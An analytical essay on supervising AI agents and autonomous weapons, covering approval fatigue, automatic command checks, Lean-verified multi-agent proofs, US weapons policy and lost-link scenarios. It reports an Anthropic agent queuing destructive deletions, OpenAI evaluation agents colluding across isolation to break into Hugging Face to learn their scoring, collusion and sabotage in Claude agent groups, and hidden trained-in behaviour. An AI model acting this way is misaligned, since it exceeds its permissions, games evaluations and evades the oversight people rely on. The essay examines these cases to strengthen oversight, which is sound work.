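People give Claude Code more freedom as they get used to it. In the February data, new users let it run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, and users who had run 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed. That's plausible, but interruptions would also rise if agents with more freedom went wrong more often, and the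 figures can't include mistakes that nobody noticed.

Requiring a person to approve every step is a poor safeguard. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

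That decline matters for span of control because someone supervising five agents, each asking for permission as often as a single agent would, reaches the fiftieth request in a fifth of the time. Having agents ask less often, about larger matters, may work better, since users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval.

An automatic check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no projects of their own at risk, so real users might be more careful. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that the check is better than constant requests, but points out that it would still have let 11% through. Neither of Anthropic's studies measured how many agents a person supervised at once.

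### Dozens of agents, then a thousand

Anthropic's work on Fermat's Last Theorem used far more agents than any proposed fighter formation has aircraft. Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in 1995, and the new project was to write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic credits the project to Tianyi Peng, one of its researchers.

In August 2026, one researcher and dozens of agents running Claude, Anthropic's AI model, took 11 days to finish a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs (Martin 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). The proof came to 13 million lines. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

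In a later experiment, 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours. One agent led and assigned work to the other 999. They started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results from the first project. The experiment doesn't show that one person can direct 1,000 agents, because no person directed them during the run. People had chosen the goal, tools and limits beforehand.

Automatic checking made this possible by improving both parts of the fan-out estimate. Interaction time falls because nobody has to read 13 million lines to know that the proof is valid. Neglect time rises because Lean rejects a faulty proof before other agents build on it. A demanding test can play a similar role in software. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini set 16 agents to write a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions a processor can run.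 Without active human intervention, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor.

Lean can't check whether a statement is the one people wanted to prove. In the Fermat project, agents usually checked that a statement was true before others worked on it, and they caught several false ones early. The checker can also be faulty. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since fixed, that made two parts of Lean interpret the same text differently. Anyone could use the resulting contradiction to "prove" anything. Anthropic guarded against such errors by running two independent checkers on its proof.

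No program can certify that a patrol protected a tanker well, as Lean can certify that a proof is correct. Software can check narrower things, such as whether an action breaks a fixed limit. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this before each consequential action and has coordinated simulated teams of 200 aircraft. A person may be able to supervise far fewer aircraft than the software can coordinate.

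### Working unattended is not the same as being supervised

A long run without interruptions might mean that nothing went wrong, or that nobody noticed. During one long session inside Anthropic, an agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of the company's computing system. It had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. According to Anthropic's account, an automatic check stopped the commands before they ran. Until then, the session would have seemed like good evidence that the agent could be left alone.

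Checking the final result wouldn't reveal this sort of problem either, because Lean would accept a valid proof even if the agent had deleted somebody's files while producing it. The 1,000-agent experiment therefore had separate controls on the agents' conduct. Each agent worked without internet access, software checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a monitor reviewed the team's actions.

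A supervisor who checks agents one at a time could also miss a group's failures, because each agent's work may look reasonable on its own. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments with groups of Claude agents, and warns that harmless quirks in individual agents might add up to harmful results.

A better way to measure oversight is to plant errors and count how many the supervisor catches, as the experiment with dangerous commands did. To find how many agents one person can direct, researchers could combine that method with NASA's design and have the same people supervise one, three and five agents. The useful limit would be the number at which they start to miss errors they would have caught with one agent, even if all the agents were still busy.

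## Human control over irreversible acts

A supervisor can often correct a missed error later, but nobody can undo a missile strike, and a deleted database or a completed bank transfer may be almost as hard to reverse. Governments have tried to define how much of the decision to use a weapon must be made by a person.

### Four standards of control

Four phrases are common in this debate, and people often use them interchangeably even though they set different requirements.

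| Phrase | Requirement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | The machine uses force only on a human command | How long ago the person gave the command, and how much they knew |
| Human on the loop | The machine can act alone, but a person oversees it and can override it | Whether the person will notice a mistake in time |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Commanders and operators can exercise judgement over the use of force, to a degree that suits the weapon and the situation | What counts as appropriate |
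| Meaningful human control | People, not machines alone, determine and answer for consequential acts | What makes control "meaningful" |

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered an answer to that last question in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
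- **Tracing:** its acts trace back to at least one person, among those who designed or used it, who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for the effects.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each act. A car that brakes for a pedestrian before the driver reacts is tracking the driver's reasons. But if an officer approves every strike on the advice of software that nobody involved understands, the officer is in the loop and the strikes still fail the tracing condition.

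Governments disagree about which standard to adopt. In September 2025, 42 states called for meaningful human control in a joint statement to the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", and British doctrine uses versions of both phrases. The UN had hoped for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. As of July the talks had not produced one, partly because countries could not agree on what they were regulating, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

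### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase dates from the directive's first version, issued in 2012. American diplomats said in 2016 that the wording was deliberately flexible, because the right level of judgment changes with the circumstances.

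The directive does not require a person to approve each strike. Michael Horowitz, the official who oversaw the 2023 revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Some people inside the Pentagon have wrongly described the policy as stricter. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* corrects a colonel who claimed in 2021 that it required a human in the decision cycle. In 2026 a Pentagon official made much the same claim to NOTUS (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

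It does distinguish weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific group, but all aircraft of a certain model do not. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human input. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. Some are exempt, such as supervised systems that defend a base against incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

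In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive within 90 days, by early September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest public one. The memorandum also places accountability for military AI in the chain of command instead of with outside regulators, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*.

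Congress may define "appropriate" itself. A Senate committee's draft defence bill would require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and that the system record how it selected targets. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, described the bill's path through Congress as uncertain.

The directive excludes cyber capabilities and anything that isn't a weapon system, so most AI agents fall outside it. It doesn't necessarily cover even military agents that handle data or computer networks, though its ideas can still inform rules for agents.

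### Who authorises a wingman's strike

The directive places duties on the people who authorise the use of a weapon, direct its use or operate it, but it doesn't specify which member of a team must give the order to fire. In a team built around a Collaborative Combat Aircraft, these duties could fall to three different people. A senior commander approves the mission and the rules of engagement. The fighter pilot directs the wingman and, in the simplest arrangement, picks the target and clears the shot. That fits the F-22 test described earlier, in which the pilot's commands to an uncrewed jet included one to engage an airborne threat. But an operator in a ground station can also clear the shot, as happened in the MQ-28's bomb test.

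How the pilot words the task matters as much as where the pilot sits. If the order is "Shoot down that aircraft", the pilot has chosen the target, so the wingman acts as a semi-autonomous weapon. "Keep enemy fighters out of this area" could let the software choose, and a wingman with permission to fire on that order would be an autonomous weapon, which normally needs senior review. The aircraft and its software could be identical in both cases. Just Security cites Anduril's Altius drone as an example of a self-imposed limit. The drone can reportedly carry out a whole attack alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to engage.

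### Approval before a lost link

A lost link, the loss of communication between an uncrewed aircraft and the people directing it, is a hard test for all four standards. Suppose a pilot finds a missile launcher parked on a road and clears an uncrewed wingman four minutes away to bomb it. Enemy jamming cuts the link after one minute, and a bus full of civilians stops beside the launcher after three.

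If the wingman drops the bomb after the link fails, there was still a human in the loop, because a person chose the target and ordered the attack. The term doesn't require the order to be recent. But the team no longer has a human on the loop, because nobody can override the aircraft.

The directive requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time, an area and other constraints that match its commander's intentions. If it can't, it must end the attack or get more input from an operator. With the link down it can't get input, so it must end the attack. But this protects the people on the bus only if somebody made the absence of civilians a constraint and the aircraft's sensors can detect that a bus has arrived. Otherwise the software will continue the attack because the time and place are still correct.

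Dropping the bomb fails Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition because the pilot would have held fire on seeing the bus, and the aircraft did not respond to that reason. Their tracing condition might still be met if the pilot knew that the wingman could not check for civilians and cleared it anyway. The pilot would then be to blame for the deaths even though nobody was in a position to prevent them. A rule that only identifies a responsible person is therefore not enough.

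If every wingman had to hold fire when it lost contact, an enemy could disarm the whole formation by jamming it. The directive does not impose such a rule. It lists jamming among the causes of failure to plan for, but adds that minimising failure does not mean "never engaging targets". Some weapons can already continue an attack without contact. The Switchblade 600, a small drone that dives into its target, can pursue a target that its operator has selected even if the link fails.

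As a compromise, the clearance could expire. The pilot might clear one target for 60 seconds, and the wingman would hold fire after that unless the pilot renewed the clearance. In the example, the clearance would have expired before the bus arrived. The right length depends on how quickly the scene can change, so a ship in open ocean might justify a longer clearance than a vehicle on a public road.

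Just Security describes a related problem with groups of targets. A commander sends a drone swarm to attack a particular formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It isn't clear whether the approval covers searching for each tank, or whether the commander would be responsible if the swarm then broke the laws of war. An expiry time would help too, but the commander would also have to specify what the swarm should do if the formation no longer exists.

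### An agent acting while its user is away

An AI agent whose user is asleep or on a flight is in much the same position as an unmanned aircraft that has lost its control link. Suppose that, before boarding a flight, a finance manager tells an agent to pay a supplier £40,000 at 18:00 and then delete the supplier's old records. At 17:55, while she is on the flight, the agent receives an email with new bank details for the supplier.

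The manager approved a payment, but not to this account. The email could be genuine or fraudulent, so the agent, like the wingman, may face an adversary. The agent makes the same mistake as the wingman if it treats the original instruction as permission to pay whoever now appears to be the supplier.

The agent has much better alternatives, though. It isn't running out of fuel, and a day's delay might cost only a late fee. It can ask one of the manager's colleagues. Unlike a wingman releasing a bomb, it can also choose a version of the task that somebody can undo, such as preparing the payment without sending it, or moving the records to an archive for 30 days. For most office work, then, a rule that would be too restrictive for a wingman is reasonable for an agent: it should not take the irreversible step if the situation has changed since the approval and nobody can confirm it.

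Waiting isn't always safe. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable, and one that waits for permission to disconnect a hacked server may give the attacker more time. The user has to identify these cases beforehand, as a commander does with an aircraft's lost-link procedure.

Systems outside the agent should also enforce the limit where possible. A bank can require a second person's approval for a new account, and a database can block immediate deletion. These limits still apply when an agent misjudges whether an act is reversible. One agent at Anthropic, for example, queued destructive deletions until an automatic check stopped it.

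### Does responsibility stay with the commander?

Militaries usually answer these problems by keeping a human commander responsible for whatever the machine does. The Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS said that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

Nichols, the Air Force officer who wants commanders to treat agents as subordinates, aims to ensure that "no human can hide behind what their agents did". When a commander delegates to a person, that person becomes answerable for how they use the authority, and the commander remains responsible for the mission. An agent can be given a task but can't answer for how it uses the authority. A commander can withdraw an agent that fails, but it has no career to lose and, in law, no guilty mind. Nichols concludes that the commander who fielded the agent must also answer for its actions,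 including orders that agents gave to other agents and that no human wrote.

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes an infantry officer taking that responsibility for the people under his command. Ramos recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009, when radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. He authorised his men to fire, but they hit the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded. He told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his.

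Ramos argues from this that people should keep making lethal decisions in close ground combat, where they have to judge intentions amid confusion. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in simpler settings such as high altitude or open ocean, which would include some of a wingman's air-to-air missions. His story is better evidence about responsibility than about accuracy, because the shot went wrong even with a person in the loop. He also says that an AI system that flagged contradictions in the reports might have changed the outcome.

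The argument for command responsibility is weaker if the commander's approval becomes routine. In a hypothetical scenario in The Cove, an Australian officer has 90 seconds to authorise a strike recommended by a partner country's AI model, and the legal adviser has 30 seconds. The officer did not build the model and cannot fully audit it. In Gaza, Israeli personnel reportedly considered AI-generated targets for about 20 seconds before approving them. The Israeli military disputes the reporting and says its systems help human analysts and don't replace them.

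The Cove proposes that commanders read back the model's recommendation, its confidence and the source of its data before they authorise a strike, and that a second person approve riskier strikes. These are suggestions for units to try. Nobody knows yet whether they work, and they would take up some of the 90 seconds. The earlier experiment with dangerous commands suggests that asking for fewer approvals would help more than adding steps to each one.

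Another objection is that a commander can't foresee what an agent will do. In *Human control of AI systems*, Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024) point out that systems built on large general-purpose models can respond differently to the same input, so an operator may not know what abnormal behaviour would look like. They argue that if automation reduces what operators can do, their responsibility should shrink to match. Nichols would instead give the commander more responsibility.

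Both positions have some merit. A commander doesn't need to foresee the exact act to be responsible for deploying a system known to be unpredictable. But if the commander could not have understood the risk, punishing them afterwards makes them a scapegoat and doesn't improve control over the system. The tracing condition suggests a way to decide between the positions: someone must understand the system well enough to answer for it before it goes into use, and if nobody does, it shouldn't be trusted with irreversible acts.

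That person need not always be the commander. The developer knows more about how the model behaves, and the official who certified it chose the tests. Nichols's proposed unit includes a technical certifying officer and a lawyer who sets limits before each mission. Each could answer for their own decisions. This would be fairer than making one officer answer for everything, provided the division is written down in advance so that they can't blame each other.

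Nichols raises the problem that copies of one model can fail together. One soldier's bad day doesn't spread to a thousand others, but a thousand agents may run on the same model and share a hidden flaw. Anthropic has shown that such flaws are possible in principle by training models with hidden behaviour that survived later safety training. Nichols replies that a commander who finds a flaw in one copy can fix them all. That's a good answer for mistakes that people can undo. For irreversible acts, the fix may come after a thousand copies have acted, so it would be safer to limit how many can act before someone checks the results.

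### Sharing control instead of supervising

Tsamados and colleagues think the underlying mistake is relying on supervision. A supervisor who mostly watches loses track of the situation and gets out of practice, and then has to step in at the worst moment. They cite the Patriot air-defence missile, which has a history of firing on friendly forces. The US Army found that Patriot operators commonly lost track of the aircraft on their screens.

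They recommend teaming, in which the person contributes throughout the task and the division of work changes as the situation does. This requires four things:

- a shared understanding of the task and of each member's abilities
- communication in both directions, including warnings when a member is struggling
- commitment to agreed actions, so that a departure from them stands out
- conventions that the team builds up by working together.

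Training this way improves on an approval button. In the lost-link example, the pilot and wingman might have agreed beforehand what to do if civilians appeared, and the wingman would have warned the pilot that it could not reliably recognise a bus.

The evidence is thin, however. Tsamados and colleagues cite a review of 76 experiments on human-machine teams, most of which took place in laboratories, using simulations and computer games. They also concede that a shared understanding is hard to achieve with models whose inner workings people can't interpret. Teaming also requires a person to be present, so although it can improve the instructions a user leaves for an agent overnight, the agent still works alone while the user sleeps.

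### Agents that coordinated outside their orders

During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the incident in August. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but many communicated and took part in the attack. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

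None of the four standards fits this case well. Having a human in the loop works when a system brings its decisions to a person, but these agents had found a way to organise without doing so. A human on the loop can override only what they notice. The agents also fail the tracking condition, because they sought information about their scores in a way that the people running the evaluation would have had good reason to forbid.

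Tracing is harder to assess. People at OpenAI chose to run the evaluation and built its safeguards, so the lack of an order to attack doesn't remove their responsibility. California sued the company in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*.

Nichols mentions an incident whose cause is easier to trace. Three of Anthropic's evaluations affected real systems because a misconfiguration gave the models internet access, although they had been told they had none. Accurate instructions and a correct configuration would have addressed the cause. At OpenAI, however, many agents adopted a shared course of action that was in none of their instructions, and correcting each agent's instructions separately might not have prevented it.

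Military doctrine gives little guidance on this. The Department of Defense lists causes of failure that include human error, software faults, jamming, decoys and enemy cyber-attacks. It also requires testers to look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", which comes closest to the OpenAI case. But its operating rules assume that a weapon follows its orders, breaks down or comes under attack. A lost-link procedure specifies what an aircraft does when it loses contact with its commander, but not what a commander should do when aircraft that are still in contact begin making plans with one another.

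A supervisor of AI agents needs control over the links between agents as well as the link to the user. This means knowing which agents can communicate, having a record of what they exchange, and being able to cut those connections even if the agents don't cooperate.
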